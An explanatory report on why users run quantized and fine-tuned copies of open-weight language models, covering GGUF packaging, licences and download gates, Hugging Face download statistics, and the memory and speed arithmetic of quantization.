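# Why users choose quantized and fine-tuned copies of open-weight AI models, and what that means for security

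## What is an open-weight model variant, and how does it reach a user?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which are families of large language models (systems that generate text). Once the parameters are public, other people can compress the model, train it further, blend it with another one, or upload it again under their own account. A variant is a changed or repackaged copy of the original, which is the version the developer published.

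Most variants sit on model hubs, sites where people download models. The largest is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models of all types. People who run a language model on their own computer typically run a compressed copy, as Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, and a third party has usually compressed it. Such third parties are republishers, people or companies that upload variants of models they did not train.

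### Weights and precision

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with a single connection, which multiplies an input of 2.0 by a weight of 0.5 to produce an output of 1.0. A real model has many such connections, each with its own weight. Where several connections end at the same node, their results are added together, and the nodes form layers, each of which feeds the next. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. After that, the weights stay fixed, even when the model runs. The "31B" in a model's name means it has roughly 31 billion weights.

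A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits (ones and zeros), which determines how precise the weight can be. Rose explains that a 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the size range and 23 for the digits, which gives about seven significant figures. Developers now commonly publish weights at 16 bits, often in a format called BF16. This format keeps the eight range bits but has only seven for the digits, which gives two or three significant figures.

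Quantization reduces this further, to eight, four or about two bits per weight. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, too few for a whole model, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It stores a whole-number code for each weight, and the program running the model multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximation of the original weight. For example, with a scale of 0.06, the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.44 are stored as 5, −2, 1 and −7, and recovered as 0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.42. The rounding errors are small, but the quantized file doesn't contain the information needed to undo them.

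Liu and Tsai describe how the software searches for the scale that minimizes the error in a block. It can count errors in the most important weights more heavily by using an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text. The scales also take up space, and the software usually stores some parts of the model at more bits than others. This is why the popular "4-bit" level Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B, according to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the most widely used quantization tool for personal computers.

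### From the developer to a laptop

Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, illustrates how an open-weight model usually reaches users. Google publishes the original on Hugging Face as a folder named *gemma-4-31B-it*. The "it" stands for "instruction-tuned", meaning that Google trained the model to follow requests. The folder holds 62.6 GB, nearly all of it in two files of 16-bit weights, and few laptops have enough memory to run a model of that size.

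A republisher then quantizes the developer's model. One way to do this is with llama.cpp, free software that runs models on ordinary computers and reads a single-file format called GGUF. Once the software is installed, its guide needs only three commands. The first converts the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF, the second quantizes that file to a chosen level, and the third starts a conversation with the model. Hugging Face also hosts a tool that makes quantized files without any installation.

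Quantizing a model takes little skill, but it does take bandwidth and disk space. The person doing it must download the full original model and store an intermediate 16-bit file before producing the smaller one. Once a republisher has done this, other users can download the small file directly. The original developer could do the same work, and Hugging Face advises developers to consider publishing quantized versions in a separate repository for users with limited computing power.

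The company Unsloth republishes Gemma 4 31B as *gemma-4-31B-it-GGUF*, which lists 21 quantized files, from about 8.5 GB to 35 GB, all made from the same original. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 quantized files of this model from four republishers: 27 from bartowski, 21 from Unsloth, three from lmstudio-community and two from ggml-org. The plain 8-bit files were identical across all four. At lower bit levels, republishers have more choices to make, such as which parts of the model keep extra bits and which sample text is used to build the importance matrix, so two files with nearly the same label can differ.

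The user then picks one file. Republishers often help with the choice, as Atomic Chat's *qwen36-27b-GGUF* does for a similar-sized Qwen model: it recommends a 16.5 GB file as the default, calls the 28.6 GB one "effectively lossless", and tells users to take the largest file that fits in memory with some room to spare. After that, one line is enough. For llama.cpp, Unsloth gives this one:

`llama-server -hf unsloth/gemma-4-31B-it-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_XL`

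The parts after "-hf" are the republisher's account, the repository and the quantization level. Someone who pastes the line gets a roughly 4-bit copy without having chosen it, and the line does not include Google's account. Ollama, a program that performs the same steps through a simpler interface, has an equivalent command, and several desktop applications need only a search box and a button. Each program downloads the file, loads it into memory and opens a chat. The model then runs on the user's own hardware, with no provider in between (local running).

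### What the download contains

Chatting with a model requires more than its weights. The GGUF format, which is part of the ggml library underlying llama.cpp, is designed to store the weights and everything else a program needs to load the model in a single file.

The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces called tokens and turns the model's output numbers back into text. It has to match the weights, because a model trained on one numbering produces nonsense with another.

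A language model receives one continuous run of tokens, so a chat template marks where the user's message stops and the reply starts. Each model family has its own markers. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows the same greeting in the formats of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and LFM2, which differ in both the markers and the name for the speaker who replies. The template also formats images, reasoning steps and descriptions of external tools. It is a script written in a small language called Jinja, and the user's program executes it.

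Templates also have bugs. Google corrected several in Gemma's template about four months after the release, including unbalanced turn markers. A GGUF file that a republisher built before the fix contains the old template until someone rebuilds the file, and the user has no particular reason to notice.

A model file also contains metadata describing the model. The ggml specification has fields for the author, the licence, the parent model and the person who did the quantizing, but all of these are optional, and programs should treat empty ones as unknown. The mandatory fields cover only what is needed to load the model. Whoever makes the file fills in the rest, and the llama.cpp quantization tool has an option for overwriting metadata. The fields are useful for sorting files, but on their own they are weak evidence of where a file came from.

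A model does not always come as a single file. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.6*, no GGUF of that model worked in Ollama because the part that processes images is in a separate file. Outside GGUF, some repositories include Python code for model designs that the standard libraries do not support, and older PyTorch weight files can run code as they load. Such code gives attackers an opening that a file containing only numbers does not.

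### The kinds of variant

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | The precision of the weights, often also the file format | The model's design and, normally, its tokenizer and template |
| Fine-tune | The values of the weights, through further training on a smaller dataset | The design and, at equal precision, roughly the file size |
| Adapter | Nothing in the original; a small set of extra weights loads on top of it | The whole original, which the user still needs |
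| Merge | The values of the weights, through blending two or more models | Usually the design that the parents share |
| Unchanged re-upload | The account, and often the conditions of access | Every weight |

The first four match the labels in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the description page that accompanies a model. The uploader names the parent model on that page, and the site infers how the two models are related unless the uploader specifies it. There is no separate label for an unchanged re-upload.

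The common method for making an adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one table of weights in the original model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these two gives a table of the same shape as the original, and the software adds the result to the original. The two smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than one per cent of the original's. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching guide, recommends publishing only the adapter by default, partly because it is small. The user must then get the exact original model from whoever controls access to it. A publisher can also merge the adapter into the weights and upload a complete model, which is more convenient and, for the person who downloads it, no different from an ordinary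 fine-tune.

People also make variants from other variants. The family tree that Laufer and colleagues drew for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 146 descendants over five generations. The original had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so quantizing tends to be the last step. A user may therefore be running a quantized copy of a model that two strangers fine-tuned in turn. The tree includes only the relations that uploaders declared.

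### Open source, licences and gates

People often call all of these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative uses the term more narrowly. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), it argues that weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify a system, and that when a developer withholds data and code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Half of the ten most-used models in a survey the Initiative cites carry a licence it approves, but that alone does not make them open-source AI by its definition. For example, Unsloth's *Gemma 4* lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but Google's repository contains no training data or training code. A republisher can compress or retrain the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from.

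A model's licence governs whether someone may use it commercially, change it or pass on copies. A gate is the set of steps someone must complete before downloading the model. The two are easy to confuse because they often come together. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* describes the gate on Meta's Llama 2, which requires users to log in, open the model's page, read the licence, fill in personal details, tick a box and submit, then wait for an email that should come within one working day. But a developer can also set strict licence terms without a gate, or gate a model that has a permissive licence.

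Some gated models are harder to access than others. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users get access automatically once they share their contact information. The developer can choose to approve requests manually instead, and under Hugging Face's rules, a user who is rejected cannot ask again. Even automatic approval requires an account, and according to the Dell Enterprise Hub documentation, the user has to make the request in a browser, so a program cannot do it unattended.

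The difference between a gate and a licence matters most once a model has been copied. A gate applies to only one repository, so a republisher can upload the same weights elsewhere without it. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user still waiting for access to Llama models got advice to look for an ungated upload, such as Unsloth's. The original licence terms still apply to a copy, since a republisher cannot grant rights it never had, but the stated licence can change. Laufer and colleagues found that stated licences drift from restrictive to permissive as models pass from parent to descendant, sometimes departing from the original's terms. A business that relies on the more permissive label takes on a legal risk it may not know about.

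### Four reasons to take a variant

Users may prefer a variant to the original for four reasons. A quantized copy may fit on hardware that the original is too large for. Running it locally may cost less than using an API, through which a provider charges by usage for access to a model on its own machines. Users can download an ungated copy without first getting approval. And a fine-tune or merge may behave differently from the original, for instance by handling a specialist field better, writing in another style, or declining fewer requests. One file can offer all four advantages, so a download alone doesn't show why the user chose it.

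## How many people use variants, and what can download counts show?

Nobody has counted the people who run variants. Most of the available figures come from Hugging Face, and they measure how many variants people upload and how often people or programs download them. Both numbers are large, but whether they mean that users prefer variants depends a good deal on what each one counts.

### Uploads

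In August 2026 Hugging Face published a survey of its own site, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, which counts derivatives, or models built from another model. According to figures quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen family has 151,448 derivatives and Google's models have 82,506. Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

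Hugging Face lists Unsloth, with its quantized copies and builds prepared for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source. The wording suggests that people name an Unsloth upload, instead of the developer's original, as the parent of their own variant. If so, many people who fine-tune a model start from Unsloth's copy, and any changes Unsloth made carry over into their variants.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, in a statement Fortune (2026) reported the day after the August survey came out. That is about twice Hugging Face's number. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, and over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. Alibaba may be using a similarly broad definition, or also counting models on other sites.

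Alibaba does very little of the compressing itself. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August survey, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. These conversions make up nearly a fifth of the 151,448 derivatives, if that total includes them. Republishers therefore supply almost all the computing time and disk space needed to make the files, and Alibaba gets a wider audience at almost no expense.

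But uploads measure supply. A republisher can quantize a model with three commands and publish a dozen versions that no one runs. According to The AI Wire, 85.6 per cent of the 2.96 million public models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The number of repositories labelled GGUF grew by 464 per cent in seven months, against 16 per cent for Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. That growth shows how active republishers are, but one has to look at downloads to learn about users.

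### Downloads

The most careful study of downloads so far is by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Several of the authors work at Hugging Face, and they had access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted no more than one download per user per day, which removes many repeats, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. (The August survey is hard to square with this, since 85.6 per cent below the threshold would leave only about 426,000 models above it a year later. Lifetime totals do not shrink, so the two counts must use different definitions, or one of them is wrong.)

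The logs do not record how each model was made, so the researchers hired annotators to read the documentation of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models stay popular for a long time, so this group contained only 2,875 models, but they accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

Within this group, supervised fine-tunes, which are models trained further on examples of the desired output, accounted for 21 per cent of downloads. Models with continued pretraining, which usually means further training on a large amount of general data, accounted for 16 per cent. Quantized copies accounted for only 4 per cent. Other figures in the same paper are much higher, so the 4 per cent alone does not show that compressed models are unpopular.

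| What Longpre and colleagues measured | Share of downloads | Which downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Models derived from another model by quantization | 4% | The 2,875 popular models |
| Models made using quantization | 3.8% | The same group, in 2024 |
| Models made using quantization | 12.2% | The same group, in 2025 |
| Everything from the account lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
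| lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community together | Over 22% | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |

Much of the gap between 4 and 12.2 per cent probably comes from the different periods the figures cover. The lower figure appears to be an average over the whole period since 2020, and quantized models hardly existed on the site for most of that time. They accounted for none of the downloads up to 2022 and 1.1 per cent in 2023, so the average is a poor guide to what people download now.

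Counting only popular models also understates the use of quantized copies. An original's downloads all go to one repository, while those of its quantized copies are split among several republishers. For example, localbench compared versions of Gemma 4 31B from four of them. Many of these repositories will never reach a weekly top 200, which can hide a large share of downloads. The account lmstudio-community, which packages models for the desktop program LM Studio, took 16.4 per cent of downloads of recent models, well ahead of DeepSeek's own account at 9.6 per cent and Qwen's at 4.6 per cent. Yet no single recent model took more than 2.8 per cent, so the account's share must come from at least six repositories, and probably many more.

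The accounts in the last two rows of the table do more than quantize models. Comfy, for example, repackages image and video generators, and some of its files may hold the original weights at full precision. The 22 per cent is therefore a fair measure of how much traffic goes through republishers, but only a rough measure of quantization.

The 21 per cent figure for fine-tunes combines developers' official releases with third-party models, and the paper does not separate the two. The annotators counted a model as derived if it started from another model's weights, whoever made it, so a developer's instruction-tuned version of its own base model counts as a fine-tune. The *gemma-4-31B-it* folder from the previous section, which this report treats as an original, would count as derived under their rule.

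These shares also cover AI models of every kind. In the annotated group, only 20.3 per cent of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. Much of the rest went to image generators and to small models that sort text or turn it into numbers for a search engine. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which take up about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per weight. A model that size fits on nearly any laptop, so there is little reason to compress it. Only users who want a much larger model might need a quantized copy, and they account for a minority of the downloads in the data. If every quantized download in 2025 had been of a text generator, quantized copies would have made up about 60 per cent of text-generator downloads. The real share is presumably lower, but it could still be several times the 12.2 per cent in the table.

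Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, avoid this problem by tracking only language models, about 1,500 of them from the main developers. They identify derivatives by the parent model each uploader names, but exclude GGUF files and copies in MLX, a format for Apple computers. They want to learn which models developers build on, and small, popular models attract many re-uploads that involve no new training. Including these would greatly overstate how many people had fine-tuned the model.

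That is a sensible choice for their purpose, but it excludes the files that most people with a personal computer would use. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen's share of new derivatives reached 69 per cent in February 2026. That share covers only fine-tunes and adapters, so it excludes all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Their download totals seem to have a similar gap. They report 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, but they track the developers' main releases, so downloading a Qwen model from Unsloth or lmstudio-community probably added nothing to that number.

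### Original against copy

Comparing downloads of one original with downloads of its own copies would be better, and the public counts partly allow this. A listing on Hugging Face shows 7.67 million downloads for the original Qwen3.8-27B and 5.2 million for an 8-bit copy. These figures leave out every GGUF copy, and there may be many. An 8-bit model of this size still takes up about 28 GB, so a good part of the 5.2 million downloads probably went to servers and workstations.

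The 8-bit copy is also from Alibaba's own account. Its users save about half the memory without having to trust a republisher, so a high share for quantized models would not by itself show that users rely on republishers. The security question depends on who made the file, which most published counts do not include.

### What one download stands for

Hugging Face counts a download when a person or a script requests a model's files, and Lambert and Brand use this broad definition. Software companies often test their code automatically after every change, and a test that needs a model may download it again each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

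The most downloaded model on Hugging Face is *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a small model used in search. The AI Wire reports that it had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that it had 255.4 million downloads in a July 2026 snapshot, or 9.1 per cent of the total for the top 3,000 models. That implies a total of about 2.8 billion, apparently for a single month, since the site publicly shows a 30-day count. Longpre and colleagues, who counted at most one download per user per day, found 2.2 billion over more than five years. The site has grown since then, but much of the difference is probably due to repeated downloads by the same users.

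Download counts can also greatly understate use. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for years. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese article on a report by Mozilla, describes how the payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day with open models on its own infrastructure. In principle, a single download could be enough to serve them all. Providers that run open models for paying customers could likewise serve many requests from one download. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to such providers, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed 18.4 trillion tokens in June 2026, but neither it nor any other model published this year is among Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded.

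Some downloads happen on other sites, such as ModelScope, which Lambert and Brand mention. Neither they nor Longpre and colleagues include the library of Ollama, one of the easiest ways to run a model at home. Ollama's users mostly run models locally, so adding its downloads would probably raise the share of quantized copies.

It is unclear whether these errors favour originals or variants overall. Automated tests probably inflate the count for originals, because a programmer is likely to write the developer's official repository into the test. But if large companies and providers mostly run the developer's own files, originals get far more use than their downloads suggest. Home users each need their own copy, and may try several before settling on one. Under the method of Longpre and colleagues, someone who tests three quantized copies on three days counts as three downloads, while a provider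 that serves a million customers from one stored original may count as one. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues advise using the data for broad trends and relative popularity, not for exact shares.

Surveys could get around this by asking people directly. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI features to applications. According to @IT, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and 50 per cent used both. But these figures don't separate developers who run the original open model from those who run a compressed copy or someone else's fine-tune. The survey also covers professionals, whose hardware and reasons differ from those of someone trying out a model on a laptop.

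### From downloads to preference

Downloading a variant shows that a user prefers it to the original only if they could have used the original. Someone with 32 GB of memory cannot load the 62.6 GB original of Gemma 4 31B, so downloading a 4-bit copy shows only that they wanted the model and took a version that would run. They might well have taken the original if their computer could hold it. The same applies to a user who downloads an ungated copy because they cannot get past an approval gate.

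Others, such as people who paste Unsloth's one-line command, never choose between versions. Some of the 16.4 per cent for lmstudio-community probably also comes from people who search for a model by name in LM Studio and take what the program offers. Even when people choose a variant deliberately, download counts don't show why, since a variant that declines fewer requests may also be quantized and ungated.

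The data show that republishers have become a major route by which models reach users. Three accounts handled over a fifth of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, and among popular models the quantized share tripled between 2024 and 2025. Quantized copies are very likely the norm for language models on personal computers, as Liu and Tsai also say, though nobody seems to have measured how common they are. There is no good evidence that variants get more use than originals across open-weight models in general, including those that companies and providers run.

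A proper test would compare the original and all its copies within one model family, count people instead of requests, and record how much memory each person had. Choosing a copy despite having enough memory for the original would show a real preference. Hugging Face's logs could supply some of this data, but the memory data would have to come from a survey or from the makers of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

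About one in six downloads of new models came from lmstudio-community alone, so a security problem in that account's files could reach a very large number of people, whether or not they would have preferred the original.

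## How does quantization lower the hardware a model needs?

A user can choose between an original and its copy only if both will run on their hardware, and that is mostly a matter of arithmetic. A program normally holds all of a model's weights in memory while it runs, and the space they take up depends on two numbers:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its parameters in fewer bits. K2-Horizon-32B, which the research institute IFM released in 2026, has a nominal 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 64 GB. The popular 4-bit level Q4_K_M averages about 4.85 bits per parameter, which reduces the total to 19.4 GB. High-end consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory, so one card can hold the 4-bit copy but not the original. The tested 16-bit setup in IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-GGUF* uses two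 H200 data-centre cards.

A model's name gives only its rough size. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-32B* lists 34.78 billion stored parameters, including the table that turns tokens into numbers, which raises the two results to 69.6 GB and 21.1 GB.

Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model from 2025 with 32.8 billion parameters, is a better test of the formula because it has a full set of quantized files. The table below uses file sizes from *Qwen_Qwen3-32B-GGUF* by bartowski, who recommends a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the card's memory. The last column applies that rule to cards with 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 80 GB.

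| Level | File size | Bits per weight | Smallest card |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (not quantized) | 65.53 GB | 16 | 80 GB |
| Q8_0 | 34.82 GB | 8.5 | 48 GB |
| Q6_K | 26.88 GB | 6.6 | 32 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 23.21 GB | 5.7 | 32 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 19.76 GB | 4.8 | 24 GB |
| Q3_K_M | 15.97 GB | 3.9 | 24 GB |
| Q2_K | 12.34 GB | 3.0 | 16 GB |
| IQ2_XXS | 9.02 GB | 2.2 | 12 GB |

Graphics cards come in fixed memory sizes, so a smaller model file doesn't always let the user run the model on a smaller card. Going from Q5_K_M to Q4_K_M saves 3.5 GB, which is enough to let the user use a smaller card. Going from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M saves another 3.8 GB, but the user still needs the same card and gets a less accurate model.

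Published comparisons can exaggerate how much quantization shrinks a model. llama.cpp's guide lists Llama 3.1 8B at 32.1 GB before quantization and 4.9 GB after, a reduction by a factor of 6.5. But 32.1 GB is the size at 32 bits per weight, and models are now usually released at 16. Compared with the 16-bit size, the reduction is by a factor of 3.3.

### Memory for the conversation

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. To produce the next token, its attention layers compare the current position with all the earlier ones. The program stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the conversation:

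cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Qwen lists 64 layers and 8 key-value heads for Qwen3-32B. The heads are parallel comparisons within a layer. The head dimension, which is how many numbers each key or value contains, is 128. With two bytes per number, one token's keys and values take 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, where the first 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. The 32,768 tokens that the model handles without special settings therefore take 8.6 GB.

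The 19.76 GB file and the memory for the model's full normal context total 28.4 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card. The 4-bit copy does fit with about half that context, or at most about 16,000 tokens, and somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs working space.

Newer designs need much less memory for context. Qwen3.8-27B also has 64 layers, but only one in four uses ordinary attention, according to *Model Card for Qwen3.8-27B (GGUF, with vision)*. The others keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. The 16 ordinary attention layers each have 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 256, so each token takes 65,536 bytes, a quarter as much as in Qwen3-32B. A context of 32,768 tokens needs 2.1 GB, and the maximum of 262,144 tokens needs 17.2 GB.

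In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) ran the previous version of this model, which has the same layout, from a 16.8 GB 4-bit file with room for 65,536 tokens. By the formula, the cache adds 4.3 GB, for a total of about 21 GB. At 32,768 tokens, the newer layout's cache is 6.4 GB smaller than Qwen3-32B's, which is more than moving from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M saves on the weights. Developers can therefore also lower the hardware requirement, and their changes reach users of both the original and its copies.

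Programs can also store the cache at lower precision, and using 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, a compressed version of another Qwen model, uses an 8-bit cache by default.

### Rounding weights in blocks

Besides its scale, a block of quantized weights often has a minimum, which is the lowest value it can represent. With 4-bit codes, the steps are:

1. Split the weights into blocks, often of 32.
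2. Find the smallest and largest weight in the block.
3. Divide the distance between them by 15, since 4-bit codes run from 0 to 15. The result is the scale.
4. Subtract the minimum from each weight, divide by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Store the codes, the scale and the minimum.

In a block of six weights, where the smallest is −0.05 and the largest is 0.40, the scale is 0.45 ÷ 15 = 0.03. The weight 0.12 is 0.17 above the minimum, and 0.17 ÷ 0.03 = 5.67, which rounds to 6. To approximate the original weight, the program computes 6 × 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.13.

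| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Stored code | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Recovered weight | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

No weight is off by more than 0.01. Without a minimum, the codes would run from about −7 to 7 and the scale would be 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.057. Most of the negative codes would go unused because the block has only one negative weight, and the largest error would rise to 0.026. Storing a minimum takes extra space, but it reduces error when a block's weights lie mostly on one side of zero.

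Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the last weight were 3.00 instead of 0.40, the scale would rise to about 0.20. The other five weights would then get the codes 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, making 0.26 and 0.30 indistinguishable. An outlier in a block of 32 can affect only the 31 other weights, whereas it could affect millions if a whole table of weights shared one scale.

Small blocks also mean more scales to store. In llama.cpp's simple Q4_0 format, a block of 32 weights has 128 bits of codes and a 16-bit scale, an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 adds a 16-bit minimum to each block, which raises the average to 5. For Qwen3-32B, bartowski's Q4_0 and Q4_1 files average slightly more, at 4.57 and 5.04 bits, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

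### K-quants

The k-quants, which include Q4_K_M, store the scales more compactly. Liu and Tsai describe how these formats group blocks into superblocks of 256 weights. In the 4-bit version, a superblock holds eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a six-bit scale and a six-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers shared across the superblock convert these back to full values. A superblock therefore uses 1,024 bits for the codes, 96 for the scales and minimums, and 32 for the shared numbers. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_0 takes the same space but doesn't store a minimum for each block.

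The last letter of a name like Q4_K_M stands for small, medium or large, and indicates how much of the model gets more bits. Q4_K_M stores most tables at 4.5 bits per weight, but uses a 6-bit format (6.56 bits with its scales) for those where errors do more harm, such as the one that produces the final output. llama.cpp's average of 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B implies that about a fifth of the weights use the larger format.

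The mix of precisions differs between models, and so does the average number of bits per weight. bartowski's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* lists 54.66 GB for the 16-bit weights and 17.77 GB for Q4_K_M, which is 5.2 bits per weight. The 4.85-bit rule of thumb would give 16.6 GB, so checking the file size is safer than calculating it from the label.

For quantization below four bits, bartowski recommends i-quants, whose names begin with "IQ", to people with Nvidia or AMD cards. The codes in an i-quant point to entries in a fixed table of values or patterns instead of evenly spaced steps. The table gives i-quants better quality for their size, but they run more slowly on a CPU than k-quants of a similar size.

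### Calibrating on sample text

A model multiplies each weight by an input, so a rounding error changes the result more when the weight's inputs are usually large. The importance matrix records the average square of each input on the sample text. When the software searches for a block's scale, it multiplies each squared rounding error by the average for the matching input.

Suppose the weights 0.50 and 0.90 share a block in which both have to get the code 1. Without an importance matrix, the best scale is 0.70, and both weights are off by 0.20. Now suppose the sample text gives the first weight inputs of around 3 and the second inputs of around 1, so the first weight's squared error counts nine times as much. The best scale becomes (9 × 0.50 + 0.90) ÷ 10 = 0.54. The first weight is now off by 0.04 and the second by 0.36, but the total squared error in the outputs falls from 0.40 to 0.14.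 The file stays the same size, and the program that runs it needs no changes.

The sample text determines which weights get this protection. For Qwen3.8-27B, bartowski used 583 pieces of 512 tokens each, or about 300,000 tokens. About 63 per cent of the pieces came from conversations with reasoning and calls to external tools, and the rest from ordinary prose. bartowski formatted the text with the model's own chat template and published both the text and the resulting matrix. The model's extra layers for guessing several tokens ahead do not run during calibration, so the matrix has no data on them, and bartowski stores them in the simple Q4_0 format in most of the files.

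Calibration is also a reason to let a republisher quantize the model. It requires running the original, and the people who most need a small copy often don't have the hardware for that.

GPTQ and AWQ are two other methods that calibrate on sample data. People mostly use them for models that run entirely on graphics cards, while GGUF files also run on ordinary processors.

GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to offset the rounding error. For example, if the weights are 0.26 and 0.36 and both inputs are 1, the correct result is 0.62. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. GPTQ rounds the first weight up by 0.04 to 0.3, then lowers the second by 0.04 to 0.32 and rounds it to 0.3, for a result of 0.6. It uses the sample data to find which inputs tend to rise and fall together, because the weights on those inputs can compensate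 for each other.

Before rounding, AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) enlarges the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs, and shrinks those inputs by the same factor. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3. Doubling the weight first gives 0.52, which rounds to 0.5. Because the input is halved, this is equivalent to using a weight of 0.25, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, provided the doubled weight does not widen the range of its block.

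All of these methods aim to lose less accuracy at a given size, and the next section looks at how well they succeed.

### Why smaller files run faster

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the hardware has to read every weight involved from memory. For a user with a single conversation, this reading usually takes longer than the calculations. The upper limit on speed is therefore:

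tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. On Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 24 GB consumer card, it is about 1,000 GB per second. If the card could hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, it would have to read 64 GB of weights for each token, which would limit it to 1,000 ÷ 64 = 15.6 tokens per second. At 4.85 bits, the weights take up 19.4 GB, and the limit rises to 1,000 ÷ 19.4 = 51.5. The card also reads the cache for every token. Qwen3-32B needs a 4.3 GB cache for 16,384 tokens, which lowers the limit to about 42.

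The saving comes almost entirely from moving less data. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, the program converts the codes back to ordinary numbers before it calculates with them. It still does all of the original model's calculations, plus the conversion. llama.cpp's measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show the effect of this extra work. The last column multiplies file size by speed to estimate how much data the hardware read per second (a GiB is about 7 per cent larger than a GB).

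| Level | File size | Tokens written per second | Prompt tokens read per second | Data read per second while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 14.96 GiB | 29.2 | 923 | 436 GiB |
| Q8_0 | 7.95 GiB | 50.9 | 865 | 405 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 GiB | 71.9 | 822 | 329 GiB |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 GiB | 71.7 | 783 | 268 GiB |
| Q2_K_S | 2.78 GiB | 90.0 | 799 | 250 GiB |
| IQ1_S | 1.87 GiB | 79.7 | 859 | 149 GiB |

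The last column falls steadily as files get smaller, because converting codes and other fixed work take up more of the time. If bandwidth were the only limit, the column would be constant. Q4_K_M is 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit file but only 2.5 times as fast, which roughly matches Rose's estimate that quantization can make models four times smaller and twice as fast. Below four bits, the gains in speed are erratic. Q3_K_M is no faster than Q4_K_M, and the smallest file in the table is slower than one 1.5 times its size. On this evidence, speed is a good reason to go down to about four bits but a weak reason to go further.

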